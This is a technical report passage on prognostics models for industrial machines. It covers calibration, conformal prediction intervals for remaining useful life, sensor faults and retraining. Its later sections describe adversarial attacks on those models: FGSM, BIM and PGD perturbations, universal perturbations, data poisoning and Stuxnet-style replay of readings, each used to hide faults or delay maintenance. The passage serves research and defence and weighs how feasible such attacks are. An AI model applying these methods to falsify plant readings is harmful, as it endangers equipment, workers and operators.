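The cost-based alarm threshold described earlier requires a calibrated classifier, meaning one whose scores are true probabilities. *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025) warns that poor calibration can lead maintenance staff to act on confident but wrong diagnoses, or to dismiss correct ones that have low confidence.

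Engineers can check calibration with a reliability diagram, which groups predictions by their stated probability and plots how often each group was right. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of a space launcher, also describes two summary measures. The expected calibration error is the average gap between each group's stated probability and its accuracy, weighted by group size. If 100 predictions with a stated probability of 90% are right 75 times, and 100 with a stated probability of 60% are right 60 times, the error is 7.5 percentage points. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a fault and the outcome, counted as 1 for a fault and 0 for no fault.

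A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides every score by a number *T* before applying softmax. Engineers choose *T* using validation data. With *T* = 2, the 97.5% in the earlier example becomes 82%. Temperature scaling doesn't change which category is most likely, but it can change whether an alarm is raised. In a two-category model, a fault probability of 0.5% becomes 6.6%, which crosses the 1% threshold from the pump example. Other corrections fit an S-shaped curve (Platt scaling) or a rising step function (isotonic regression) to the scores.

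Rare faults make calibration hard to check at the probabilities that matter most. If a classifier correctly gives each of 100 pumps a 1% probability of a fault, there is still a 37% chance that none of them has one. A classifier that is well calibrated on known faults may also be miscalibrated on new ones.

### An interval around remaining useful life

A forecast of RUL needs a range of values. Conformal prediction builds one from the model's past errors, whatever type of model it is. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation*, explain the simplest version, split conformal prediction. With 99 calibration engines and a 10% error allowance, it works as follows:

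1. Train the model on other engines, keeping the 99 calibration engines out of training.
2. Predict the RUL of each calibration engine at one point in its life, and record the absolute error.
3. Sort the *n* errors and take the one at position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the error allowance and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, or the 90th smallest error.
4. Add this error to each new prediction and subtract it to get the two ends of the interval. If the 90th smallest error is 18 cycles, a prediction of 60 cycles becomes an interval of 42 to 78.

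The method works because the new engine's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. A 90% interval requires at least nine calibration errors, and a 95% interval at least 19. With fewer, the rank required by the formula exceeds the number of calibration errors, and the interval becomes infinite.

The 90% coverage is an average over engines, so it can be lower for a particular group. The basic method also gives every interval the same width, although RUL is usually easier to predict near failure. Conformalised quantile regression varies the width by training a model to predict a lower and an upper limit, then using the calibration errors to adjust both. It gave the narrowest intervals on average in Javanmardi and Hüllermeier's tests on the simulated C-MAPSS engines.

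Maintenance planners care most about the lower end of the interval. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) proposes removing a compressor when the lower end reaches a safety limit. It calculates the intervals using Gaussian process regression, which usually gives wider intervals far from its training data. In three scenarios, the 95% intervals contained the true value 93.2%, 97.1% and 94.8% of the time. These figures are averages over the compressor's whole life, so coverage could still be poor just before failure, when the removal decision matters most.

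### When the guarantee no longer holds

The ranking argument holds only if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. If the calibration engines flew short, cool routes and the new one flies in a hot desert, its prediction error is more likely to be among the largest, so the interval will be too narrow.

Ninety-nine overlapping time windows from one engine share most of their readings, so they show how the model's errors vary within that engine but not between engines. If the training data included other windows from that engine, the calibration errors will also be too small.

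Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, measured this second effect on C-MAPSS. They calibrated one set of 95% intervals on whole engines kept out of training and another on rows drawn at random from all the training engines, then tested both sets on new engines. The last two columns show the lowest coverage in any of five RUL bands.

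| Method | Whole engines | Random rows | Whole engines, worst band | Random rows, worst band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 96% | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 95% | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 91% | 91% | 80% |

Calibrating on whole engines gave close to the target coverage, but the split conformal intervals were about 80 cycles wide, on a scale that stops at 125. A prediction of 60 cycles would have a range of roughly 20 to 100, which is little help in choosing between two maintenance dates.

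Lawal and colleagues also trained models on data from engines with compressor wear and tested them on a set that included fan wear. Split conformal intervals still covered 94% of cases, perhaps partly because they were so wide. Coverage was much lower when models had to predict beyond the range of their training data, averaging 46% across five such datasets and 11 methods for producing 95% intervals. One of these datasets covers a ship's gas turbine, with training data up to 21 knots and test data at 24 to 27 knots. A Gaussian process with default settings covered every test case, but its intervals were twice as wide as the full range of the quantity it was predicting.

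Decision trees extrapolate poorly because they predict a constant beyond the last value at which they split. In a dataset on the heating needs of buildings, 95% intervals from tree-based models covered only 2% to 4% of cases with more glazing than the training data. Random forests, which did well on unseen bearings in the previous section, share this weakness.

Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. Suppose ten of the 99 errors have a weight of 1 and the other 89 have a weight of 0.01. The effective sample size is

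(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² = 10.89² / 10.01 ≈ 12,

so the 99 errors are worth about 12. If the new case also has a weight of 1, the calibration errors hold 10.89/11.89, or 92%, of the total weight. That is enough for a 90% interval but not for a 95% one, which becomes infinite. In practice, an infinite interval is an abstention.

In Lawal and colleagues' tests, this method abstained on every gas-turbine case at the higher speeds, which was sensible because the calibration data contained nothing comparable. On the engines with the added fan wear, it abstained on 37% of cases, and its predictions covered the true remaining life in 97% of the rest. But because the weights depend only on the inputs, they cannot correct for a change in how sensor readings relate to remaining life.

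### Sensors that fail on their own

A sensor can develop a constant error (bias) or a growing one (drift), become noisy, get stuck at one value, or stop reporting (dropout). These are ordinary reliability problems, not deliberate changes to the readings by an attacker.

The effect of a sensor fault depends on the features the model uses. A bias *b* raises the signal's mean by *b* but leaves its variance unchanged. Random noise with variance τ² raises the signal's variance by τ² and barely changes the mean. If the noise is as strong as the vibration itself, the measured variance doubles, which could look like wear.

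*The Impact of Sensor Faults on Condition Monitoring of a Hydraulic Actuator*, a 2025 PHM Society paper by Adams, DeCollo and colleagues, tested how well models withstand sensor faults. The researchers trained classifiers on data from a hydraulic rig with 17 sensors to judge the condition of its cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. They added noise or a bias to the training data and left the test data clean. The experiment therefore simulates a laboratory training its model on data from faulty sensors, and it does not show what happens when a sensor fails in service.

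A fault in one sensor made little difference, probably because the other 16 provided enough information. With noise in several sensors, models that used only the variance soon got worse, while models that used only the mean kept performing well until more than ten sensors were noisy. Bias quickly harmed the mean-based models but did not affect the variance-based ones. Using both features slowed the decline, and random forests were more robust than single trees. Adams and colleagues conclude that larger feature sets and more complex models may be preferable where sensor faults are likely.

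They also considered adversarial training, which adds examples altered to mislead the model. They argue that it represents natural sensor faults poorly because it tends to select the most damaging changes, which may be impossible on a real system. This is reasonable, since a biased sensor shifts all its readings by the same amount, whereas an adversarial change can shift each one differently. But they did not compare the two kinds of training.

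An engineer could prepare for failures in service by adding realistic faults to copies of the training and test data. Adams and colleagues have released software that adds six types of fault. Simple rules can also catch some failures before the data reach the model. A long run of identical readings suggests a stuck sensor, and the model should abstain when readings are missing, because filling the gaps with zeros creates false data. Drift is harder to catch because it can look like gradual wear. A second sensor or a check against the physics of the machine can help.

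### Watching for change and deciding when to retrain

The easiest way to monitor a model in service is to compare its new inputs with its training data, but many changes in the inputs are harmless. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of business data from the COVID-19 pandemic, found that two standard tests detected a shift in every task but could not distinguish harmless shifts from ones that made the prediction intervals unreliable. In a factory, such tests could detect a shift each summer, when every temperature sensor reads higher, without showing whether it was harmless.

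Input checks can also miss a harmful change. Lawal and colleagues trained models to estimate carbon monoxide from low-cost street sensors, using data from before December, and tested them on the following months. For each input, at most 1.6% of the later readings fell outside the range in the training data. Yet the 95% intervals from one model, a Gaussian process, contained the true value in only 69% to 74% of cases each month from December to March. Winter weather and ageing sensors had changed the relationship between the readings and the gas concentration.

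Detecting that kind of change requires confirmed outcomes, such as inspection findings or measured failure times. If a model's 90% intervals are still valid, about two in 20 should miss the true value. Six or more misses would happen only about 1% of the time, assuming independent cases, and would be a good reason to investigate. Maintenance makes such checks harder because no one can observe how long a part replaced early would have lasted. The recorded failures are then mostly parts that failed sooner than expected, which can make the model look too optimistic.

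The right response depends on the cause. If a sensor has drifted, the crew should repair it, because a model retrained on its readings could learn to treat them as normal. If the model still ranks machines correctly but its intervals are too narrow, recalibrating on recent errors may be enough. Adaptive conformal methods do this continuously, widening the intervals after misses and narrowing them after successes. In the pandemic study, this restored average coverage after a severe shift, but the predictions became much less informative.

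Retraining makes more sense after a lasting change, such as a new bearing design, or once the crew has confirmed examples of a new fault. Wei notes that retraining from scratch requires all the old data, which a company may not have kept or may not be allowed to use. Training further on the new fault alone is faster, but the model may become less accurate on the old faults. Engineers can compromise by storing some examples of each old fault and mixing them with the new data. Whichever method they use, they should repeat the tests on the old faults before putting the new model into service.

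### What abstention costs in staff time

Lawal and colleagues point out that abstaining passes the decision on without resolving the uncertainty. They recommend reporting a model's abstention rate alongside its coverage, because a model could otherwise appear more accurate by abstaining on hard cases.

Suppose a company checks 1,000 gearboxes once a week, one of them has an unfamiliar fault, and an analyst needs half an hour to review each case the model rejects. If the model rejects 14% of healthy cases, as the more sensitive of Wei's two models did, the company has about 143 needless reviews a week, which would take 71 hours, or nearly two full-time analysts. At a rejection rate of 1.12%, as in Li and colleagues' study, the needless reviews would take less than six hours.

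The extra reviews may still be worth their cost, which is about $4,300 at $60 an hour. In Wei's test, the more sensitive model flagged 98% of the unfamiliar faults and the other flagged 78%. If a missed fault costs $495,000, as in the pump example, the higher detection rate saves an average of about $99,000 per unfamiliar fault, provided that the analyst always recognises the fault.

But that calculation assumes that someone reviews every flagged case. If the company has only 20 hours a week for reviews, its analysts can review 40 of the roughly 144 cases the more sensitive model flags. If they picked cases at random, they would find the fault 27% of the time. The less sensitive model flagged no healthy cases in Wei's test, so the analysts could review everything it flagged and would find the fault 78% of the time. Reviewing the most uncertain cases first might reduce this difference, and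 a second sensor reading might settle some cases without an analyst.

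## Why deliberate manipulation is a particular concern for machine monitoring

An intruder who alters sensor readings on purpose can choose the changes that mislead the model most, either to hide a fault or to make a healthy machine look faulty. Errors from an accidental sensor failure are unrelated to the model's weaknesses. Intruders have falsified industrial readings in real attacks, but the two campaigns described below fed false data to operators' displays and control software, not to PHM models. The concern about PHM models rests mostly on laboratory studies and on reasoning about what an intruder could gain.

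### How a small change can mislead a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. *Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns* (Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition, which also requires that the original be a real example the model classifies correctly and that the alteration not change the true answer. For instance, a model might correctly detect a cracked inner ring from a recording of a pump's bearing. An attacker could then alter the recording so that the model labels the pump healthy, even though the ring is still cracked.

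Yan, Yang and Qiu (2021), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of PHM algorithms*, write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. If **x** is the list of true readings and **y** the output that the attack is aimed at, the attacker looks for altered readings **x′** that

maximise *L*(**x′**, **y**), subject to ‖**x′** − **x**‖ ≤ ε.

*L* measures how far the model's output has moved in the attacker's favour. The perturbation budget, ε, is usually the largest change allowed to any single value.

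A deliberate change to sensor readings can affect a classifier more than ordinary noise does, even when the change to each reading is much smaller than the noise. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 2,048 readings, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 1. The noise mostly cancels out across readings, so it typically shifts the score by about √2,048, or 45. An intruder who knows the weights can lower the score by 205 by moving every reading just 0.1 in the direction that reduces it. This is about four and a half times the effect of the noise, from changes a tenth of its size. For small enough changes, a neural network often behaves much like a weighted sum.

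### Hiding a fault or inventing one

Yan and colleagues describe two aims for an attack on fault detection. The attacker can alter readings from a faulty machine so that the model misses the fault, or alter readings from healthy machines to cause many false alarms, which waste staff time and may cause needless stoppages. Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, describe the same aims for estimates of remaining useful life (RUL), where too high an estimate delays a repair and too low an estimate brings it forward.

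In the earlier pump example, a hidden fault costs the operator 99 times as much as a false alarm. But where each stop costs a million dollars, as in the earlier compressor exercise, an attacker can do as much financial damage by faking a fault as by hiding one.

A lower alarm threshold makes it harder for the intruder to hide a fault but easier to cause a false alarm. Many classifiers add up evidence on the scale of log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of a fault. The pump example's 1% threshold corresponds to log-odds of −4.6. A healthy pump with a fault probability of 0.1% has log-odds of −6.9, so the intruder must raise its score by 2.3 to cause a false alarm. A faulty pump with a probability of 99% has log-odds of 4.6, so hiding the fault means lowering its score by 9.2. With a 50% threshold, the false alarm would take a shift of 6.9 and hiding the fault would take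 4.6.

An attacker could also put the monitoring out of use by causing enough false alarms. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities*, warns that a high error rate can make a model unusable. In the Apache trial, repeated false alarms led the evaluators to stop processing data from the auxiliary power unit, although no attacker was involved.

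### Altered readings and poisoned training data

NIST (2025) distinguishes attacks on machine learning by when they take place. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the inputs to a model already in service. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with training, for example by adding or changing training examples, so that the model learns incorrectly. A backdoor attack combines the two. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to live readings to trigger a wrong answer.

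Yan and colleagues, Habibollahi Najaf Abadi, and Mode and Hoque all study evasion. Poisoning may deserve more attention than it gets, because fault examples are scarce. In the fuse-testing competition described earlier, which had about nine training samples for each failure mode, changing three labels would corrupt a third of a typical class. A model of normal behaviour has a similar weakness. If readings from a worn bearing got into its healthy data, it could learn to treat wear as normal.

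Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model and its training data, while a black-box attack assumes almost none, although the attacker may be able to submit inputs and see the model's outputs. NIST calls anything in between grey-box. For example, the attacker might know which features a model uses but not what kind of model it is.

### How machine monitoring differs from image recognition

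Much of the research on adversarial examples has used images, and the case for special concern about machine monitoring rests partly on the claim that manipulated sensor data are more dangerous. Echauz and colleagues call the danger particularly acute in industrial control, where a malfunction can blow up a furnace or bring down a power grid. Their argument rests on these consequences, as their experiments used handwritten digits and malware and did not test industrial machines. Image errors can also be deadly, for instance in a self-driving car.

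A clearer difference is that people are poor judges of raw sensor data. Anyone can see that an altered photograph of a school bus still shows a bus, but few people could tell whether a vibration trace comes from a cracked bearing. Yan and colleagues plotted signals before and after their attack, judged the changes almost invisible, and concluded that they would most likely go undetected in real operation. That conclusion goes too far, because plants can check readings with software, and a vibration analyst would look at the envelope spectrum as well as the raw trace. If the spectrum still showed a peak at the inner-ring fault frequency when the model classified the bearing as healthy, the analyst would have good reason to doubt the model.

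For images, a small perturbation budget limits changes to roughly what a person would overlook. If nobody looks at a machine's readings and no software checks them, an intruder doesn't need to keep the changes small, so a study that allows only tiny changes may understate the risk.

Sensor noise partly hides an intruder's changes. In the example with 2,048 readings, the changes would raise the standard deviation of the noise by only about 0.5%, which a check on the overall vibration level would probably miss. However, Yan and colleagues point out that sensor readings also depend on one another and on earlier readings, which complicates both attacks and defences. An intruder who altered each sensor separately could easily produce a combination of readings that almost never occurs in a healthy machine, like the opposite temperature changes in the earlier pump example.

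Readings may also pass through several computers before they reach the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Agencies Release New Guidance to Secure Industrial Networks* reports on advice led by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which warns that the connections used for remote monitoring and predictive maintenance increase the risk of physical harm, environmental damage and disruption. PHM shares this exposure with other fields such as medical imaging, where images also cross networks.

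Finally, manipulation can do harm slowly, by delaying a needed repair. In the earlier pump calculation, a bearing with an estimated 35 days left needed replacing at once, at a cost of $50,000. If an intruder raised the estimate to 80 days, the crew would not replace it, and the expected cost would be about $185,000. When the bearing failed, the crew might well blame an ordinary forecasting error.

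But the delay also gives the operator time to notice. To keep the estimate high for 30 days, the intruder would have to alter 720 hourly readings. If each altered reading had an independent 0.5% chance of arousing suspicion, the intruder would have less than a 3% chance of going unnoticed for the month. The actual chance would be higher, because a check that misses one careful alteration will probably miss the next.

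### Falsified readings in real attacks

The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 after it attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to Communications of the ACM, it damaged almost 1,000 centrifuges. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two separate attacks, one on the system that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure and a later one on their speed. The malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop during an attack. Operators' screens showed a plant running normally, and the controller's legitimate program and any software alarms received the same false values.

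Stuxnet replayed copies of real readings, so its makers did not need an adversarial example. The copied readings would probably have deceived any health-monitoring model that used the same data, unless something checked for exact repetition.

A more recent campaign hit several US sectors. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which seven US agencies issued in April and updated in July, describes attacks on programmable logic controllers, the small computers that control industrial equipment. Intruders tampered with the controllers' project files and manipulated the data on operators' displays. In a few cases, this disrupted operations and caused financial losses.

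Neither campaign is a documented attack on a PHM model. Such an attack may still have occurred, and a successful one could be hard to recognise because classifiers also miss faults when no one has interfered. Echauz and colleagues argue that intent to deceive cannot be determined from an input's numbers.

Stuxnet also prompted a proposal to use health monitoring as a defence. According to Communications of the ACM, three Iranian researchers put extra sensors on a propane compressor and trained a neural network on its normal behaviour, so that the network could detect trouble even if the control system's data were false. In their tests, it detected attacks early enough to shut the machine down. Outside specialists were sceptical. Sujeet Shenoi of the University of Tulsa said that each machine would need its own model, updated continually as the machine wore, and that malware as thorough as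 Stuxnet might compromise the new system too. An engineer at the bearing maker SKF added that a combination of readings can be harmful even when each is within its normal range.

### What official bodies advise

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, a document from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies warn that attackers can manipulate an AI system's data, model or software to cause wrong results or bypass safety measures. They ask operators to include adversarial inputs and data poisoning in their threat models, and to train staff to check a model's output against other sensors or their own senses.

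CISA also recommends sending data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network. This helps protect the machine if someone takes over the AI system, but the model can still receive false readings. The agencies also write that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for operational technology.

The guidance includes a fictional plan to predict an industrial generator's failures 30 days ahead. The only risk it lists is that poor predictions could lead to premature replacement. It omits the risk of missing a failure, which is usually the more expensive error and the obvious one for an attacker to cause if they wanted to damage the generator. The plan does require false alarms to be rare and the system to log any access or changes to the data.

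In October 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that adding AI to operational technology creates new risks and new targets, and that attackers are using AI to work faster and on a larger scale (ExecutiveGov, *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*). US agencies had given a specific example in August of attackers using AI to write scripts for exploiting industrial controllers (Infosecurity Magazine, *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*). The warnings about AI-assisted attackers concern industrial systems in general, so they are weak evidence of a threat to PHM models.

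In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, says that plants following the existing ISA/IEC 62443 security standards should face little risk from embedded AI. The standards divide a plant into zones and allow only approved communication between them. These restrictions are a good defense against an AI system that sends data where it shouldn't. They are less effective against false readings that arrive over an approved connection, although they should make such readings harder to insert.

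### Why an intruder might not bother

Anyone able to alter a machine's readings may have simpler ways to do harm. Stuxnet's makers controlled the centrifuges and used false readings to conceal the attack, and the intruders in the 2026 campaign tampered with the controllers. Even someone who could alter only the readings might find it easier to replay old ones than to calculate an adversarial example. AI tools make direct attacks easier and may do the same for elaborate ones.

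This objection is a strong reason not to treat adversarial examples as the main threat, but a weaker reason to dismiss falsified readings in general. CISA describes a predictive-maintenance system with read-only access to plant data. An intruder in such a system could alter what the model receives but couldn't command the machine. An intruder who wants to avoid detection also has a reason to falsify readings, because a missed repair attracts less suspicion than a sabotaged controller.

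Another common objection is that the published attacks assume too much knowledge. Yan and colleagues give the attacker full knowledge of the model, which Habibollahi Najaf Abadi considers unrealistic. NIST agrees that this is a very strong assumption, but explains that researchers study these white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system would perform in the worst case. A model that resists a fully informed attacker should also resist one who knows less. However, a successful white-box attack does little to show how likely a real attack is.

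Attackers who don't know a model's details can also build a substitute, because adversarial examples made for one model often mislead another. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi trained a substitute network on 40% of a set of Case Western Reserve University bearing recordings, used it to alter another 20%, and tested the altered examples on different types of classifier trained on the remaining 40%. Most of the classifiers became less accurate, but because all the data came from the same set, the attacker's data was much closer to the target's than an outsider could expect to get. Mode and Hoque also found that attacks transferred between RUL models, but those models all used the same set of simulated engines.

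Operators who build on public models may make their systems easier to attack. The Nokia study described earlier added only a small network to the public Chronos-2 model, so an attacker could download most of that system.

The altered data may also be physically impossible. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi changed 12 computed features, not the vibration signal, and raised or lowered each by the same amount. One of those features, the impulse factor (peak divided by average absolute value), always equals the product of two others, the crest factor (peak divided by root mean square) and the shape factor (root mean square divided by average absolute value). Changing the three separately will generally break this equality, and then no real signal could have produced them. Yan and colleagues altered the readings directly, using a method designed for images. They dropped its requirement that every value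 stay between 0 and 255, the range of pixel values, but did not replace it with each sensor's physical range.

Physics limits what a machine can do, but someone can still change a reading in a message. An impossible reading exposes the manipulation only if software or a person checks for it. Physical limits are therefore most useful as a basis for defence, and as a reason to doubt that a reported attack would work as well on a plant that checks readings against them.

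Many machines also have protection that doesn't depend on the PHM model, such as a relief valve or a switch that stops a motor when it overheats. With these devices, a hidden fault may cause an unplanned stop instead of a disaster, though the operator still pays for the stop and perhaps for a ruined bearing. They are less reassuring if they share sensors or computers with the system under attack, and Langner's account of Stuxnet includes an attack on the protection system itself. Some machines, such as a helicopter's rotor drive in flight, also can't be stopped safely at once. And none of these devices prevents an intruder from making the model report a fault that doesn't exist, because they act only when the machine is in real danger.

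## Measuring how far small sensor changes mislead the models

Researchers test a model's robustness by searching for the most damaging change to its inputs within a fixed limit. In tests since 2020, such changes have made fault detectors and remaining-life models much less accurate, often by altering each reading by a few per cent or less. But most of these tests used simulated data and gave the attacker full knowledge of the model. The tests are good evidence that the models are sensitive to small changes, but weak evidence that an attack on a working plant would succeed.

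### How a robustness test works

The tester takes a trained model and recorded readings, and chooses the perturbation budget ε. For each test case, a program searches for the most damaging alteration within that budget. The tester then measures accuracy on the altered readings, usually for several budgets. The search may miss the worst case, so a model can be less robust than its test score suggests.

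Suppose a model estimates a compressor's remaining useful life (RUL) in days as

RUL = 100 − 80*t* − 50*v* + 30*p*,

where *t*, *v* and *p* are temperature, vibration and outlet pressure, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With *t* = 0.6, *v* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.5, the estimate is 47 days. The plant services the compressor when the estimate falls below 50.

An attacker who wants to delay the service has to raise the estimate. With a budget of 0.02, the most effective attack lowers temperature and vibration by 0.02 each and raises pressure by 0.02. This adds 0.02 × (80 + 50 + 30) = 3.2 days, which brings the estimate to 50.2 and postpones the service. A tester can also calculate the smallest budget that changes the decision, here 3/160, or about 0.019.

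### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for images in 2014, finds this kind of change in one step:

**x′** = **x** + ε × sign(∇*L*(**x**)).

*L* is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, and its gradient, ∇*L*, lists how fast *L* rises with each input. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry, so it moves every input by the full budget. In the compressor example, *L* is the RUL estimate and the gradient is (−80, −50, 30), so FGSM makes the changes described above.

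The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

**x′**₀ = **x**,

**x′**ᵢ₊₁ = clip(**x′**ᵢ + α × sign(∇*L*(**x′**ᵢ))).

The clip function keeps each value within ε of its original. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same but usually starts from a random point within that limit.

The extra steps gain nothing on a linear model, because its gradient is the same everywhere, but they can help on a neural network, whose gradient changes with the inputs. Suppose part of a model's output is the product of two readings, *a* = 0.3 and *b* = −0.1, and the attacker wants to raise it with a budget of 0.2 for each reading. The product starts at −0.03. Because *b* is negative, FGSM lowers *a* to 0.1 while raising *b* to 0.1, which gives 0.01. BIM starts in the same direction but raises *a* once *b* becomes positive. It ends with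 *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1, for a product of 0.05. This is an increase of 0.08, twice that of FGSM.

All three methods need the model's gradient, so they are white-box attacks unless the attacker calculates the changes on a substitute model.

### Hiding faults in a simulated chemical plant

Downs and Vogel published the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation of a real chemical plant, in 1993. Its five main units turn four reactants into two products. The standard dataset records 52 variables (41 measurements and 11 control settings) every three minutes. It has 500 training runs of normal operation and 500 of each of 20 faults, more than any real plant could supply. The faults include the loss of a feed and a sudden change in the temperature of the cooling water.

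Yan and colleagues used these data in 2021 to attack a detector that learns normal behaviour. A recurrent network predicted each reading from the previous six hours of data, and the detector used the Mahalanobis distance of the residuals as its anomaly score. The researchers used BIM to raise the score of healthy cases and lower the score of faulty ones.

| Budget ε | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.937 |
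| 0.00025 | 0.884 |
| 0.00825 | 0.687 |
| 0.035 | 0.621 |

At the largest budget, a random faulty case outscored a random healthy one only 62% of the time (an AUROC of 0.62), down from 94%. However, this test combines two attacks, one on faulty readings and one on healthy ones. An intruder who only wanted to hide a fault would leave the healthy readings alone, so the AUROC would probably fall less.

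The Mahalanobis distance may help explain the surprising drop at the smallest budget, because it gives opposite changes in correlated sensors a large weight, as in the earlier pump example. If two residuals each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.999, moving one up by 0.1 and the other down by 0.1 gives a squared distance of 20, above that example's 1% alarm threshold of 9.2.

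Such small changes probably would not survive in a real plant. A 12-bit converter, a common way to digitise a sensor signal, divides the sensor's range into 4,096 steps, each about 0.00024 of the range, so rounding could erase or distort a change of 0.00025. The larger budgets avoid this problem. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Pozdnyakov et al., 2024) later compared attacks and defences on the same simulated plant.

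### Overestimating the life of simulated engines

Yan and colleagues also attacked a convolutional network that estimated RUL on one of the C-MAPSS engine subsets. Its mean squared error rose from 243 to 421 at ε = 0.025, and to 1,504 at ε = 0.065. Squaring exaggerates the first increase, which is 73% in mean squared error but about a third in root mean square error, from 15.6 to 20.5 cycles. At ε = 0.065, the root mean square error reached 38.8 cycles.

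In 2020, Mode and Hoque compared a one-step attack (FGSM) with an iterated one (BIM) on C-MAPSS. They tested three networks on the 37 test engines with at least 150 cycles of data. With ε = 0.3, FGSM raised the root mean square error by 194% to 234%, depending on the network. BIM, using 100 steps of 0.003, raised it by 394% to 451%. BIM increased the error of the most accurate network, a type of recurrent network called a GRU, from 5.8 to about 31 cycles. The paper's percentages for individual engines do not match its predictions, so these averages are better evidence.

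The GRU's estimates for one engine show how such an attack could delay maintenance. During the attack, the estimated RUL stayed almost constant for 104 cycles with FGSM and 129 with BIM before it began to fall. The engine would have looked healthy to an engineer watching the trend.

In the same year, Zhou, Canady and colleagues tested models on three C-MAPSS tasks in *Overcoming Adversarial Perturbations in Data-driven Prognostics Through Semantic Structural Context-driven Deep Learning*. One model judged whether an engine had 15 or fewer cycles left, another classified its phase as steady, degrading or critical, and a third estimated its RUL. The attacker used 50 steps of PGD and could change the 21 sensor readings but not the three control settings. The budget, which limits how far each reading can change, is a percentage of that sensor's range.

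| Budget | Near failure or not, accuracy | Three phases, accuracy | RUL, mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.6% | 82.8% | 13.4 cycles |
| 2% | 55.9% | 58.1% | 47.1 cycles |
| 4% | 19.4% | 57.0% | 59.6 cycles |
| 10% | 2.2% | 58.1% | 73.1 cycles |

The three-phase model's accuracy rises slightly, from 57.0% with a 4% budget to 58.1% with a 10% budget. Any change that the 4% budget allows is also possible with the 10% budget, so a perfect search could never leave the model more accurate at 10%. The search therefore missed some successful alterations, and the model's apparent resistance to larger changes may reflect a weak attack.

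With a 2% budget, attacks meant to raise the RUL estimate produced an average error of 45.9 cycles, compared with 34.2 for attacks meant to lower it. This difference is bad for operators, since overestimates are usually the more harmful mistake.

Neither Yan and colleagues nor Mode and Hoque report how random noise of the same size affects their models. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the added error comes from choosing the changes carefully and how much from the models being fragile to any disturbance. If random noise adds nearly as much error, the operator has a reliability problem even without an attack.

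### Attacks that need less access

Mode and Hoque also measured how well an attack calculated on one of their networks works against another (the target). The table gives the target's root mean square error, in cycles, after a BIM attack. The figures for attacks calculated on the target itself are derived from the percentage increases.

| Target | No attack | Calculated on the target | Calculated on the other two networks |
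|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 7.9 | 39 | 30 and 31 |
| LSTM | 5.8 | 32 | 20 and 28 |
| GRU | 5.8 | 31 | 19 and 24 |

The transferred attacks did between half and nine-tenths as much damage as the direct ones. An outsider without the targets' training data would probably do less damage.

A universal perturbation also removes the need to calculate a new change for every input. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) found that a single fixed pattern could make image classifiers mislabel most natural images. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based Prognostics* (Basak, Rathore and colleagues, 2021) looked for an equivalent pattern for C-MAPSS engines. Its algorithm goes through a set of examples. Whenever the current pattern doesn't raise the RUL estimate enough, the algorithm adds the smallest change that would, then clips the pattern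 to the allowed size.

Limited to 1% of each sensor's range, the pattern raised the share of estimates that were more than 10% too high from 28% to 87% for an LSTM network and from 21% to 82% for a GRU. Patterns calculated on one network worked almost as well on the other, raising the share to 85% on the LSTM and 81% on the GRU. An intruder could therefore prepare the attack in advance and would need little computing power during it.

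The 10% criterion is easy to meet for engines near failure. If an engine has ten cycles left, an estimate of just over 11 counts as misleading the model, although the error might not change the maintenance plan. The average percentage error is more informative, and for the LSTM it rose from 15% to 48%.

The pattern would also be difficult to add to live data. Each window in the test covers 80 cycles, and the pattern has a separate value for every position in the window. As the window slides forward, the same reading moves from position 80 to 79 and then to 78, so it would need a different alteration each time. An attacker who controlled the data just before they entered the model could do this, but one who falsified each reading once, on its way to the database, could not. A constant offset for each sensor would avoid the problem but give the attacker much less freedom.

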